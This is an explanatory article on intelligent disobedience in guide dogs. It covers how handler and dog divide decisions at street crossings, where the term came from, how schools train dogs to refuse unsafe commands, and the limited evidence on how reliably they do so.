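# Intelligent disobedience in guide dogs and assistive robots

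## Who decides what in a guide dog team

A guide dog leads a blind or partially sighted person, the handler, around obstacles and across streets. The dog usually does as the handler asks, but guide dog schools also train it to refuse an instruction that would take the handler into danger, which they call intelligent disobedience. Roboticists and theorists have since adopted the idea for machines that guide or assist people. It raises the general question of when a subordinate should override someone who cannot perceive the hazard, and where that permission ends.

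The standard example is a street crossing. A handler is walking to a shop two blocks away, with a busy street on her left, and knows she has one side street to cross. The dog stops at the kerb, and she finds the edge with her foot and listens. The cars beside her have been waiting at a red light. When they pull away together, she infers that the cross traffic has stopped. She says the dog's name and "forward", with a small sweep of her right hand, and waits for the dog to step off first. It stays still because one of the cars is turning into the side street, across their path. She feels only that the harness handle has not moved, so she keeps waiting. After the car passes, she praises the dog and listens again. When she repeats "forward", the dog steps down and she follows.

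Two American guide dog schools divide the work of crossing a street between handler and dog in roughly the same way. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* on street crossings tells handlers to line up straight at the kerb, wait for a fresh surge of traffic, and let the dog enter the street first. In *Seeing Eye Dogs*, from The Seeing Eye, the oldest guide dog school in the United States, the handler listens and gives the command, while the dog watches for cars that turn on red, run the light or otherwise enter the crossing.

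### The handler's job and the dog's

The handler navigates. The journalist Michael Lenehan, in *Four Ways to Walk a Dog, part 3*, reports from The Seeing Eye that its dogs do not typically respond to commands such as "library" or "coffee shop", so their handlers must tell them right, left or forward at every junction. People have long misunderstood this. Time's *Education*, a 1930s report on the school, explains that the blind man must know his own route and that the dog warns him when the way is impassable. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* on orientation states that handlers must know where they are and where they want to go before they can work well with the dog.

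The handler also decides when to cross, and does it by ear, because dogs do not read traffic lights. Nor do they learn to stop for the top lamp and go for the bottom one, a popular belief that Lenehan mentions and the Israel Guide Dog Center corrects. The handler has to work out whether the lights keep to a fixed pattern, whether a turning lane has its own signal and whether pedestrians need to press a button. Some lights respond to a sensor in the road, and Guide Dogs for the Blind warns that a single waiting car may trigger only seven seconds of crossing time. The school advises against crossing if other noise drowns out the traffic. At a confusing junction, it suggests asking someone for help rather than leaving the decision to the dog.

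The dog's job is to hold the line of travel, stop at kerbs and steps, and steer round obstacles with enough room for both dog and handler. Pete Jackson, the trainer Lenehan followed, compared this to the dog's body growing two and a half feet wider. The dog must also allow for the handler's height, since it can walk under a branch that would hit the handler's head.

All this, including the dog's permission to refuse a command, applies only while the handler is holding the harness handle. Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* on guidework explains that the dog has no responsibility to guide until the handler has taken the handle and spoken a command. Until then, it just accompanies her. Jackson similarly allowed no intelligent disobedience during the daily obedience drill, which was separate from guide work and required his dogs to sit and come on command.

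The dog and handler also communicate through the handle, a stiff, U-shaped bar on the dog's harness. The handler holds it in her left hand, walks beside the dog's hip and keeps a slight backward pull on it, so that she feels any change of pace or direction at once. If the dog slows, there may be a kerb or an obstacle ahead. If it leans, she follows the pull around the obstacle. If she says "forward" and feels no pull, the dog may be refusing, or it may need a moment to take in the command. She can only find out by waiting, so Guide Dogs for the Blind tells handlers not to step off as they speak.

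The schools describe responsibility for a safe crossing differently. The Seeing Eye writes that the dog must keep the handler safe from cars that enter the crossing. *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023), a lecture from the Ohio school Pilot Dogs, makes the handler responsible for ensuring that it is safe to enter the street, and the dog responsible for evasive action if a moving car then threatens them. Pilot Dogs adds that nobody can guarantee that the dog will respond correctly. Its wording is more prudent because it makes the dog a second check on a decision that the handler has already made with care. A handler who says "forward" merely to find out whether the road is clear skips the first check.

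### What counts as intelligent disobedience

A command is an instruction from the handler to the guide, whether the guide is a dog or a robot. Guide Dogs for the Blind prefers the word "cue" and describes it as a request that the dog will sometimes refuse as unsafe or impossible. The school defines "forward" as a cue to set off from a standstill and keep a consistent line until the dog meets an obstacle or a change in level. A dog that walks to the next kerb and stops there has therefore obeyed the command.

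A guide dog shows intelligent disobedience when it deliberately refuses a command because obeying would endanger the handler. The Seeing Eye gives the examples of a command to cross against traffic and a command to step off an empty subway platform.

Ordinary disobedience has nothing to do with safety. One of Jackson's dogs, for example, slowed down to sniff a patch of grass. Fear is harder to classify because it can make a dog obey or refuse when it should not. Lenehan watched a nervous young dog he calls Mickey step into the street as soon as he heard "forward", then stop and look around anxiously. Jackson said Mickey had been too afraid of him to check the road first. Such a dog is prone to missed hazards, where it obeys a command it should refuse. Pilot Dogs describes the opposite problem, in which dogs become so alert to traffic that they begin to "stick" at kerbs. A dog that sticks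 at an empty road is making a needless refusal, but the handler cannot detect this through the handle, which stays as still as it would for a car. Guide Dogs for the Blind advises handlers with a hesitant dog to reassess the street before repeating the command, which is sound advice whether or not a car is coming.

When the handler says "forward" and the dog goes round a letter box or another routine obstacle, it is carrying out the command, not refusing it.

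Stopping at a barrier looks more like a refusal, because the dog stands still while the handler wants to go on. According to Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Guide Dog Class Lecture* on barricades and traffic encounters, when an obstacle blocks the whole path, the dog should bring the handler close enough to touch it. The dog should not turn ninety degrees unless she commands it, so that she keeps her orientation. She identifies the obstacle and then directs the dog around it, usually by way of the street. Pilot Dogs' *Working Without Sidewalks* (2023) gives two further reasons for the stop. It lets the handler know that the dog has left its line because of an obstacle and not a distraction, and it gives her time to listen for traffic before the team walks into the road. The dog is showing the handler something she can check by touch, unlike a turning car.

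Schools do not always distinguish between these behaviours. The Israel Guide Dog Center counts it as intelligent disobedience when a dog refuses to leave the kerb in front of a speeding car, stops short of a wide gap between the kerb and a bus, or chooses a safe detour around construction blocking the handler's chosen pavement. The first two examples fit the definition above. The detour is different because the dog also chooses another route after declining the command.

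### Veto, takeover and the perceptual gap

A veto is an override that only blocks an action and leaves the next choice to the handler. In a takeover, the guide chooses a different action and carries it out. A dog's refusal to step off the kerb is a veto, because the handler can still choose to wait, listen again, repeat the command or walk to another junction.

A veto may not be enough halfway across a road, where standing still can be as dangerous as going on. Depending on the vehicle, the dog may stop, back up or speed up, and the handler has to go with it. Pilot Dogs uses the term "traffic check" for any action a dog takes to avoid a moving vehicle. The term covers vetoes, takeovers and some moves that don't override the handler, as when a dog waiting at the kerb takes a few steps back from a large lorry turning in front of it.

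During a takeover, the handler defers almost completely to the dog. If a car is idling across the crosswalk, Guide Dogs for the Blind tells handlers not to direct the dog in front of it or behind it, because the dog would already have gone around if there were room. The dog controls the team's movement for only a few seconds, and the handler chooses the destination throughout. Once the vehicle has passed, the dog continues across or the handler says "curb" to get it moving again. If the team has backed up, the handler may need to check which way she is facing.

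In the usual case, both kinds of override rest on a perceptual gap: guide and handler differ in what they can perceive, as opposed to what they want. The handler at the kerb wants to reach the far side unhurt. Had she known about the turning car she would not have said "forward", so the dog's refusal gives her what she would have asked for with better information. One way to test for a perceptual gap is to imagine telling the handler what the guide perceived. If she would withdraw the command, the gap explains the disagreement. If she already knows that the path ahead is flooded and wants to wade through it anyway, then she and a guide that holds her back differ in their wishes, or in how much risk they will accept, and it is much less clear why the guide should prevail. (The dog that wants to sniff the grass also differs from its handler in its wishes, and nobody thinks that it should win.)

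Real crossings can be less clear-cut than this. Guide Dogs for the Blind reminds handlers that a dog may judge traffic differently from them, and that some dogs go closer to vehicles while others want more space. A cautious dog might refuse a crossing that a fully informed handler would have made. The handler also knows things that the dog does not, such as how long the light will stay green. How well the handler can judge traffic also depends on the street. Hybrid and electric cars are hard to hear at low speed, and Pilot Dogs points out that rounded kerbs let drivers turn into side roads faster than square ones did. Both changes make the handler's evidence less reliable, so more depends on what the dog sees.

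### Where the practice and the term come from

Writers praised guide dogs for holding back at roads well before anyone founded a school to train them. The American Foundation for the Blind's *Mobility, Key to Independence*, a history of how blind people have got around, quotes William Hanks Levy, a blind English author who listed the guide dog's virtues in 1872. These included crossing roads "only when quite safe" and not leaving its master even for the choicest bone. Johann Wilhelm Klein, an educator of the blind in the Habsburg Empire, had described a rigid harness and a way of training dog and master as early as 1819.

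Organised training began in Germany during the First World War. 神作 (2003), in *盲導犬による視覚障害者の歩行支援*, a Japanese review of walking with guide dogs, dates the first training centre for blinded soldiers to 1916 and a school for them to 1923. The American Foundation for the Blind credits the idea to Gerhard Stalling, a town councillor who directed the training of army search dogs at Oldenburg, and says about 4,000 guide dogs were working in Germany a decade after the war. The French army tried a different system, in which the dog did the navigating by learning its master's daily routes and taking him to a destination on command. This system soon died out, but the dog's role may not have been the reason, since the system also lacked specialised breeding and trained instructors.

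Dorothy Harrison Eustis, an American who bred and trained shepherd dogs in Switzerland, visited the German school at Potsdam and wrote about it in November 1927. Her article, reprinted in The Saturday Evening Post's *The Post Article That Launched the Seeing Eye Program* (2016), describes dogs that pull back at kerbs and sit down for approaching traffic. She wrote that the dog "must have perfect obedience and yet he cannot be a machine". This is close to what was later called intelligent disobedience, but not quite the same, because Eustis wanted the dog to obey all commands and to act on its own if sudden violence threatened. She also watched a man order his dog to take him to the tobacco shop, a kind of command that Lenehan says Seeing Eye dogs do not typically follow.

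Morris Frank, a young blind man from Nashville, read the article, trained in Switzerland with a dog called Buddy, and in June 1928 crossed New York streets with her in front of reporters. The Seeing Eye was incorporated in Nashville on 29 January 1929 and moved in 1931 to New Jersey, where the climate suited training better (The Seeing Eye, 2024). The school now says intelligent disobedience sets its training apart from other programmes, which is hard to believe today because Guide Dogs for the Blind, Pilot Dogs and the Israel Guide Dog Center all describe the same behaviour in their own dogs.

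The origin of the phrase "intelligent disobedience" is less certain. It seems to go back at least to a New York Herald Tribune report of 4 April 1935 on the hundreds of blind people hoping for a dog from The Seeing Eye. If so, it probably began at the school or in press coverage of it. A common claim is that the phrase has been in use since at least 1936, a date that comes from an article by Elizabeth VanDyke in the Hartford Courant of 26 July 1936. Its headline described dogs that "Not Only See But Think For Sightless" but did not contain the phrase, and the claim is sometimes only that the concept is that old. Neither article shows who coined the phrase.

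## How guide dogs are trained to refuse a command

Guide dogs learn to obey "forward" well before they learn to refuse it. The Seeing Eye's *Stage 3* (2024) describes a course in which each dog arrives after a year with a volunteer family, spends a month settling in, and then joins a group of seven to nine dogs that one instructor trains for four months. The dogs first practice coming, sitting, lying down and staying on command. After about a week, they start working on the streets of Morristown, the school's home town, on routes that become steadily harder. The school wants dogs that enjoy cooperating with people, and says that intelligence has little to do with how trainable a dog is. Because it picks dogs that are inclined to do what people want, it also has to teach them when to disobey.

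Guide Dogs for the Blind's *Focus on the Phases* (2023), a series of posts about that school's training, follows the same order. The dog starts on quiet streets, where it learns to pull into the harness, stop with its front feet on the kerb and go round obstacles. It then repeats these skills in less orderly places, including roads without pavements, and begins training in intelligent disobedience. The school gives the example of a handler who asks to go on without having noticed an electric car waiting in a driveway. Later, on what the school calls "highly choreographed routes", a staff member in a training vehicle pulls out in front of the dog. The instructor teaches the dog to stop with a safe gap, and then to wait, back up or speed ahead depending on what the vehicle does next. They repeat this many times, and work on train platforms comes later.

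According to *Phase 7* (2010), an older description from the school that a puppy raiser reposted, instructors first show the dog a traffic problem and how to deal with it. Then, in formal training, the dog has to choose the response itself. Dogs may also practise some of the movements before they meet staged cars. *Training Phases*, a puppy-raising club's summary of guide dog training, lists a "back-up chute" among the earliest exercises, presumably a narrow passage in which the dog learns to walk backwards.

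In Whole Dog Journal's *Intelligent Disobedience*, the trainer Pat Miller describes how to teach refusal to a dog that already responds reliably to "forward". The instructor brings the dog to a barrier, ditch or low sign and gives the command, but clicks a small hand-held device and gives the dog a treat before it can take a step. The dog has already learned that the click means food. The instructor touches the obstacle so that the dog connects it with the reward for staying put, and then encourages the dog to find a way round. Once the dog reliably refuses at obstacles, it moves on to narrow passages and eventually to traffic. The Israel Guide Dog Center also stages reversing cars, sudden drops and silent electric scooters, and makes the scenes busier as the dog improves.

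### How the hazard comes to outrank the command

Psychologists would call "forward" a discriminative stimulus, a signal that a particular action will now earn a reward. Trainers first strengthen this signal by rewarding the dog for stepping off when it hears the word. They then add staged hazards. If a car is coming, the dog earns a reward only by staying where it is after "forward", and stepping off earns nothing or a correction. Stepping off still earns praise or food when the road is clear. After enough trials of both kinds, the dog responds to the word and the scene together. The hazard takes priority over the command in the sense that, when the two have conflicted, the hazard has predicted which action earns the reward.

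Trials on a clear road matter as much as trials with traffic. If an instructor said "forward" only in front of cars, the dog would learn that the word means "stay". Miller relays guide dog trainers' reports that learning to refuse doesn't make a dog less willing to go when the way is clear. This seems too optimistic, because Pilot Dogs tells handlers to suspend traffic practice for a few days if a dog starts to balk at kerbs, and that advice would be pointless if the two responses never interfered.

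Handlers can maintain the dog's refusal after training with a drill, ideally done once on every walk. The handler walks with the main road on her right and stops at a quiet side road. She waits until a car approaches from the left in the near lane and, just before it pulls in front of her, says "forward" in an ordinary voice. If the dog stays, she praises it gently. If the dog starts to move, she checks it with the handle and says "No, watch!" Once the car has gone, she reassesses the crossing and gives a normal "forward" when the road is clear. Pilot Dogs limits the drill to near traffic and forbids handlers to start crossing a road to test the dog on the far lanes.

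A weakness of the drill is that the handler omits her usual hand signal while the car approaches, because the driver might see it and stop, and gives it only when the road is clear. Dogs attend to body language even more than to speech, as Pilot Dogs' *Guidework Commands* (2023) explains, so a dog could pass the drill every day by waiting for the hand signal and ignoring the car. The dog is also refusing a weaker command than it would face on a real walk, when the handler believes the road is clear and gives the word and gesture together. Ordinary traffic presumably makes up for some of this, since real drivers appear whether or not the handler has signaled.

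A sighted instructor can create a similar problem without meaning to. She sees the car coming and may stiffen slightly as she says "forward". If the dog learns to refuse only when its instructor tenses up, it won't refuse for a handler who hasn't noticed the car. The Seeing Eye guards against this by having blindfolded instructors walk each dog halfway through training, and again on a harder route at the start of the fourth month, with a training manager close behind. Instructors at Guide Dogs for the Blind can choose to do a similar walk in a sleep shade near the end of training.

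The Seeing Eye's last test also involves the blind handler. In *Seeing is Believing*, Parmar (2010) describes Ginger Bennett telling her golden retriever, Payton, to go "forward" and following the dog into the road just as a van was about to cut across them. Payton halted, and the jolt through the harness signalled Bennett to step back on to the kerb. The driver then lowered his window to congratulate them on passing. Bennett had not known the van was there, so she could not have given the dog any hint about it.

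### Punishment and reward

Trainers have taught refusal with both pain and food. Miller writes that twenty or thirty years ago instructors rapped a cane against obstacles to alarm the dog, and walked dogs into moving cars to teach them to stop for traffic. Traditional training at Guide Dogs for the Blind sounds milder. In *Guide Dogs for the Blind changes training methods* (Richmond, 2014), Michele Pouliot, who joined the school in 1974 and later led its change of method, says she had learned to wait for a dog to make a mistake, correct it and then praise the right response.

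Punishing a dog with an unpleasant encounter with a car gives it a reason to avoid the next car, but the dog may instead come to fear something else that was present, such as the street, the harness or the instructor. Mickey, the nervous young dog at The Seeing Eye, obeyed "forward" without checking the road because he was afraid of his trainer. A dog that comes to fear traffic in general may refuse to leave the kerb at all. The dog also learns from a correction only that it made a mistake, not whether it should have stopped, backed up or hurried on.

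Guide Dogs for the Blind had a more practical reason to change. Its clients were getting older and did better with dogs that were more sensitive and easier to manage. Pouliot says in an interview with Julie Gordon, *The Dynamics of Being a Changemaker* (2013), that traditional training rarely gave such dogs the confidence to guide. The school began the switch in 2006 and had to retrain 65 trainers on two campuses while continuing its regular work. Some trainers who were open to the new method still wanted to go back to punishment for a single subject when results came slowly.

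Rewards can also teach the wrong behaviour. A dog that gets food for standing still at a kerb has some incentive to stand still at every kerb, which would produce needless refusals. Where the dog gets the food matters too. Pouliot taught her own dog Listo to back away from her across a ring, clicking while he moved backwards but letting him run to her for the treat. He backed more and more slowly because he had learned that each click meant he was about to run forward. When she started to deliver the treat behind him, he sped up. The same mistake could spoil a guide dog's retreat from a car. Guide Dogs for the Blind has its dogs take food in their working position so that they don't swing round and leave the handler facing the wrong way.

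Guide Dogs for the Blind has a related rule for handlers who bump into an obstacle the dog should have steered around. While touching the obstacle, they must not praise the dog, feed it or tap the obstacle, because the dog would mistake the obstacle for a target. They can reward the dog only after it has led them past. When the dog overruns a kerb, however, the handler praises it there, because that is where it should stop next time.

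Richmond reports that roughly 45 to 50 percent of the dogs entering formal training became guide dogs under the old method, and 60 to 85 percent under the new, reward-based one. These numbers come from the school that made the change, and nobody assigned dogs to the two methods at random. In *Clicker Training at GDB*, the school credits clicker training only "in part" for its success rates. Graduation also depends on much more than how a dog handles traffic, so the figures cannot show that dogs trained with food refuse dangerous commands more reliably. They do suggest that a school can give up most punishment and still supply working dogs.

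Many schools still mix rewards and corrections. In Guiding Eyes' *Guide Work Basics & Troubleshooting*, the handler rewards good work with treats and praise, and uses corrections that range from a light tug on the harness for a brush against something to a leash correction for full contact. Pilot Dogs' *Navigating Obstacles* tells handlers to presume the dog was at fault if they are unsure who caused a bump. This is hard to defend, because correcting the dog for the handler's mistake punishes good work. The same presumption would be dangerous when a dog refuses to leave the kerb. The handler often cannot tell a justified refusal from a needless one, and if she corrects the dog for stopping because of a car she missed, she is training it to obey next time.

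### What the dog may do about a car

Refusing to leave the kerb is the simplest response in a traffic check. *Phase 7* lists four responses the dog learns to choose between when a vehicle threatens the team: stop, hold its line while stopped, back up, or "scoot forward" along the line of travel. The dog also learns to face the vehicle and to carry on when the danger has passed. Guide Dogs for the Blind also accepts keeping the same pace, or watching the vehicle without doing anything obvious.

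No single response is safe for every car. If a car shoots out of a driveway just ahead, the dog should stop or back up. But the blind handler Michael Hingson (2008), in *Traffic*, describes drivers who do not slow down for a pedestrian because they have timed their approach to pass just behind. Stopping or backing up could then put the team in the car's path, while continuing forward would take them clear of it. A dog rewarded only for stopping would do the wrong thing in that situation. Instructors therefore judge whether the dog has kept a safe distance between the team and the vehicle, and leave it some freedom in how it does so.

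Dogs also respond to traffic in different ways. Some back straight up and others curve, and some speed past a car that another dog would watch while walking steadily by. Guide Dogs for the Blind describes all of these responses as appropriate and uses traffic lessons in class to help handlers learn what their own dogs tend to do. But if watching a car counts as a correct response, the handler cannot feel whether the dog has judged the car harmless or failed to notice it. An instructor walking behind can see where the dog is looking, but a handler on her own has to trust that it is watching.

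The dogs' responses change with experience. Pilot Dogs says that a dog from a quiet rural area may be "rusty" when its team moves to town, while dogs in gridlocked cities grow bolder and go closer to slow vehicles than they did in class. The school calls this boldness normal and generally no cause for concern. It looks like habituation, the fading of a response to something that repeatedly proves harmless, and it seems reasonable as long as the dogs are bolder only around slow cars.

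Hingson's diary describes a day's training from the handler's side. An instructor in a hybrid car drove at him and his new dog, Africa, around a few blocks of San Rafael, California. First the car blocked their path from a driveway, and Africa stopped a few feet short of it. Hingson explains that she had to leave a gap because the driver could move unexpectedly and might clip them both. A little later the car shot out of another driveway. Africa stopped and quickly pulled him back, and he gave her praise and food. She often began to react long before he could hear the car.

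### Edges, drops and branches

At a platform edge, a guide dog should obey "forward" when a train is standing there with its doors open, but refuse when there is no train, because obeying would lead its handler on to the track. In *Phase 6* (2015), another reposted description of training phases, the dogs begin at practice drop-offs that mimic subway and rail platforms. They then practise avoiding the edge when there is no train and boarding when there is one. They need both exercises because a dog that had practised only the first might refuse to board.

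A dog's concern for its own safety partly helps the instructor teach it to stop at a drop. Miller points out that a dog doesn't want to step off a cliff any more than a person does. But a dog can hop down from a ledge that would injure its handler, so it has to learn what height is unsafe for a person. That concern doesn't help with a low branch, because the dog can walk safely underneath.

A guide dog can learn to avoid obstacles at its handler's head height only by noticing what happens to her. Guide Dogs for the Blind teaches its dogs that a sudden stop, without the usual word "halt", may mean they have made a mistake. When a branch hits the handler, she stops suddenly and perhaps says "ouch". She then takes the dog back a few steps and lets it approach again, rewarding it with praise and food if it stops in time. Some accounts credit the biologist Jakob von Uexküll and his colleague Emanuel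 Sarris with a training cart, from about 1931, that taught dogs to allow for a person's height and width, but a first-hand description is hard to find.

Guide dogs never become completely reliable at avoiding overhead obstacles. Pilot Dogs warns that dogs do not naturally look up while walking, and that they miss these obstacles more often than others, especially in unfamiliar places. Branches hang lower when they are wet or covered in snow, so a dog may lead its handler into one that it has passed safely all summer. When the dog stops for no apparent reason, the handler feels ahead with her foot for a kerb or step, sweeps her right arm from side to side, and then reaches over her head. If she finds a branch, she can put her hand in front of her face, duck and walk on.

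### What the handler has to do

A dog can refuse "forward" only if the handler gives it time to. Guiding Eyes tells handlers that the dog should always move first after a command, and that this matters most at street crossings, where it may need to override the handler. According to Pilot Dogs, if the handler steps into the street as she speaks, pushes the dog on with the harness or pulls it with the leash, the dog will assume that it is no longer responsible for checking the road. It learns that she wants an instant response to "forward", and its traffic work can easily break down. An impatient handler could thus unintentionally undo, in a few months, training that took up a good part of the course.

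When the dog refuses, the handler has to resist the urge to insist. The Israel Guide Dog Center calls this one of the hardest parts of the process, particularly for people who are new to blindness. In its account, a graduate named Eitan heard the beep of a pedestrian light in Tel Aviv and told his dog Luna to go forward. She stayed put, and when he tried again she backed up slightly. Moments later a motorcycle ran the red light. The school chose this anecdote, and it isn't evidence of how often such refusals are right. But it shows why repeating the command can feel reasonable, since Eitan had walked the route hundreds of times and had heard the signal to cross.

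If the dog backs up, the handler backs up with it and tries to keep facing the same way. She doesn't need to know what the dog has seen. Guide Dogs for the Blind asks her to give only verbal praise at first, so that the dog can keep watching the vehicle, and to save patting and other rewards until they are safely out of the street.

Sometimes a handler says "forward" and then realises that she has misread the traffic. Guide Dogs for the Blind tells her to halt the dog, praise it heartily and stay on the kerb or take one step back to it. The dog had obeyed her, and without the praise it could take the sudden stop as a sign that it had done something wrong. If they are already more than a couple of strides into the road, she should normally carry on. Drivers will expect her to keep going, and turning round may bring her face to face with one of them or leave her unsure which way she is facing.

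If she loses her direction in the middle of the road, she stops briefly, keeps hold of the handle, and turns her shoulders towards the line she means to follow. She then says "curb", the command to find the far kerb, and follows the dog once it moves the way she expects. When they arrive, she praises the dog however badly the crossing went, because anger there would make it reluctant to approach the next kerb. If the mistake was serious, they cross back and repeat the approach, starting fifteen to twenty paces from the corner.

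### "Hup up"

Handlers also need a way to get a dog moving when it has stalled for no good reason. Many say "hup up", also spelled "hop up" or, by Guide Dogs for the Blind, "hopp-up". Bennett says "Hup! Hup!" to speed Payton along a corridor, and Pilot Dogs uses "let's go". Handlers use the command to resume work that has already begun, and "forward" to start from a standstill. Guide Dogs for the Blind varies the tone of voice with the purpose: gentle to bring the dog closer to a kerb, stair or obstacle just out of reach, firm to get its attention back, and enthusiastic to make it go faster.

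A handler says "hup up" when she thinks the dog has no reason to hang back, but she may be wrong, because a dog that has stopped for a silent car feels much like a daydreaming one through the handle. If "hup up" always moved the dog, its refusal would last only until she lost patience. Miller says that the dog should hold its ground in traffic no matter how strongly the handler urges it on. To teach this, the instructor would need to give both "forward" and "hup up" in front of staged hazards and reward the dog for ignoring them. A second command may deserve some weight if the handler has listened again before giving it, but simply insisting gives the dog no new information about the road.

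Even the gentle use needs care around vehicles. When Africa stopped short of the car in the driveway, Hingson "hopped her up" to it to confirm what was blocking the path, closing the gap she had correctly left. This was safe in his lesson because one instructor was driving and another was walking with him. On an ordinary street, a handler would do better to listen for an engine first, though a hybrid might be too quiet to hear. Pilot Dogs' general advice is that a handler who finds nothing with her foot and arm should use "let's go" to bring the dog nearer to whatever made it stop. This works well for a kerb or a fence, but it carries the same risk if the dog has stopped for a moving car, because the handler needs to stay well away from it.

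### Telling the dog that a hazard is known

Handlers often want to continue past something the dog has stopped for. A staircase is a common example, since it is dangerous when unexpected but usable once the handler knows it is there. According to a popular account, guide dogs refuse to go down stairs until the handler shows that she knows about them by saying a word reserved for staircases. This claim seems to be based on a 1999 article in the Tampa Tribune.

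The schools' lists of commands do not suggest that this is general practice. Guide Dogs for the Blind teaches "forward", "right", "left", "halt", "hopp-up", "curb" and "steady". Pilot Dogs teaches "forward", "right", "left", "straight", "steady" and "let's go". Neither list has a word for stairs, and neither school needs one, because a dog that stops at the top of a staircase has completed the "forward" command, just as it has when it stops at a kerb. The handler finds the edge with her foot and says "forward" again to go down. Individual schools or handlers may well have used a special word, though.

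The dog only has to stop at every change in level and wait for the next command, so it doesn't need to work out whether the handler knows about the stairs. The stop gives the handler a chance to find the edge, and a second "forward" normally means that she has found it. The same rule would be dangerous with a car, because the handler may repeat "forward" without having learned of the danger. A repeated command should therefore send the dog forward at a staircase, but the dog should continue to refuse when there is traffic ahead or at an empty platform edge. The Seeing Eye's *Access & Advocacy* also mentions stopping for steps separately from refusing to go forward when it is unsafe.

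Leaving the kerb to get round a barrier combines the two situations, because the handler can check the drop to the road with her foot but may miss the traffic. In Pilot Dogs' procedure, the dog brings her to the side kerb and stops. She listens, and if she decides the road is too dangerous, she turns back and finds another route. If the road is on her right and sounds clear, she steps down into it while the dog stays at the kerb. She turns left before saying "forward". The dog then steps down after her, and they walk round the barrier until she says "curb", the command to return to the pavement.

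When the road is on her right, the handler steps down first. This shows the dog that she knows about the drop, but it reverses the rule that the dog should enter the street before her. The dog can still refuse to follow, or react to a car once they are both in the road, but it can no longer keep her on the kerb, so she depends more on her hearing. When the road is on her left, she says "forward" from the kerb and stays slightly behind the dog, so it keeps its usual chance to refuse. Pilot Dogs advises getting sighted help the first time she meets such an obstacle, especially on a busy road.

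## How reliably guide dogs refuse, and what they understand

Guide dog schools have described how they teach refusal, but there are far less detailed measurements of how well it works. It would be useful to know how often dogs miss hazards and how often they refuse needlessly, but published figures for either are hard to find. The available evidence consists of a few small experiments, some surveys on related questions and many handlers' stories.

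### How close a car has to come

The closest thing to a direct measurement is a five-page Japanese study from 2007. It looked at how guide dogs learn to recognise moving cars, because schools had no firm guidelines on how many traffic sessions a dog needs or how to run them. Dogs without traffic training showed little aversion to moving cars. The study attributes this to most of them having enjoyed car outings with the volunteers who raised them. Trained dogs did respond, but only once a car was within about one metre, especially if it came from the left, the right or behind. They responded more slowly when concentrating on something in front of them, such as a kerb or an obstacle.

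A dog that first reacts when a car is one metre away can hardly pull a walking person clear, because a car covers that distance in about a third of a second at 10 km/h and about an eighth of a second at 30 km/h. The one-metre figure is rough, since the study's abstract gives neither the number of dogs nor the speed of the cars. The researchers still drew practical conclusions from it, discussing how much distance a dog should keep from a car, whether traffic training could start in puppyhood, and what advice handlers need.

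Handlers often describe much better performance. Hingson, for example, reported that his dog Africa often reacted to the training car before he could hear it. Both reports could be accurate. The cars in Hingson's lesson came out of driveways ahead of the team, a pattern his dog had presumably practiced many times, while the Japanese dogs did worst with cars from the side and from behind.

Stopping for an approaching car is also a different task from refusing "forward" at a kerb, where the dog is already standing still and the turning car may be several metres away when the handler gives the command. If trained dogs reacted only when a car was one metre away, they would often step off the kerb and then have to stop in the road, as Payton did in front of the van in Bennett's final test.

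A school could measure how reliably a dog refuses by staging hazards and counting its refusals, but it would need many trials. If a dog refused correctly in 20 out of 20 trials, its true rate of missed hazards could still be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, because a dog that misses one hazard in seven would get through 20 trials without a mistake about one time in twenty. Lowering that upper limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 faultless trials. Even then, the result would apply only to staged cars, which a dog may learn to recognise.

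### Collisions, near misses and failed dogs

Accident surveys could fill part of the gap if they counted guide dog teams separately, but the Australian charity Guide Dogs NSW/ACT surveyed blind and vision-impaired people in general. According to the website Freedom2Live, half had had a near miss with a vehicle while trying to cross a road in the previous five years. One in 15 had been hit by a vehicle. Cars accounted for 53 per cent of these collisions, bicycles for 18 per cent and buses for 11 per cent. The charity's chief executive, Graeme White, said most incidents involved cars that failed to stop or give way at a marked crossing.

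These figures combine people who walk with a dog, with a cane or with neither, so they cannot show whether a dog lowers the risk. A separate count for dog users would help only if it also recorded how many roads they crossed, and which ones. In *Perceived changes to travel habits*, a survey of guide dog users, 6 per cent avoided busy traffic and roundabouts, and 12 per cent travelled independently with their dogs only on familiar routes. People who avoid the most dangerous roads will have fewer collisions however well their dogs work. An American survey of blind pedestrians' accidents asked about falls and blows to the head but not about traffic.

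The evidence on how guide dog teams handle quiet electric cars is an anecdote. It comes from a handler who wrote to a mailing list for guide dog users about her dog, Jaxi, and Jarvis (2016) replied to her in *intersections/quiet cars/issues loosing line of ssight and recovering from it*. The two had waited at a T-junction while a car turned right across their path. The handler assumed the junction was now empty and said "forward". Jaxi set off but stopped before they had crossed the first lane. Worried about standing in traffic, the handler repeated "forward" a few times, but Jaxi would not move. Then a car in the next lane, which had made no sound until it moved, turned left.

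Jaxi's refusal in the road was intelligent disobedience, and she rightly kept it up under repeated commands. Whether she should have stepped off the kerb is harder to judge. The handler, who was on her fourth guide dog, thought Jaxi should not have started a crossing she could not finish. But the car was standing still, and dogs get little practice with this problem after they leave school, since Pilot Dogs tells handlers not to test them on far lanes. Jarvis, who trains her own dogs, also wanted Jaxi to learn to wait at the kerb for a car sitting in a far lane, but struggled to think of a way to teach this without a sighted helper.

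There is also no figure for the share of dogs that fail training because of traffic work. Schools and researchers tend to report whether a dog qualified, or broad traits that went with success. Mizukoshi, Kondo and Nakamura (2007), in *Continuous behavior observation of guide dog training*, observed eight dogs every two weeks from their first day of training, on a course through a residential area that their trainers did not otherwise use. The dogs that became guides differed from the rest in how well they concentrated, how often they looked away from where they were going, how many stress reactions they showed, how many commands they needed and how they carried their tails. With only eight dogs, these findings need testing in a larger study, but they suggest that attention matters, which fits the slower reactions of the busy dogs in the Japanese traffic study.

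Research on qualified dogs has the same limitation. A New Zealand study of how well handlers and dogs suited each other classed about a quarter of the matches as unsuccessful, mostly because of the dog's working behaviour, which could mean anything from pulling in harness to walking out in front of cars. Nobody can give handlers a failure rate for safe conduct in traffic, although it came first when researchers in Britain interviewed 63 handlers about what they valued in a dog, according to Faunalytics' *Let Me Lead*.

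### Does the dog know why it is refusing?

When a guide dog correctly refuses to walk in front of a car, it may know that its handler cannot see the car and be trying to protect her. A simpler explanation is that the dog is doing what earned a reward in training, and her safety is a by-product of how the instructor designed the lessons.

The two accounts predict the same behaviour in front of a staged car, so watching good refusals cannot show which is right. They predict different behaviour in situations that the training did not cover. For example, a dog that understood its handler's blindness should also treat her differently from a sighted person when it wants something from her.

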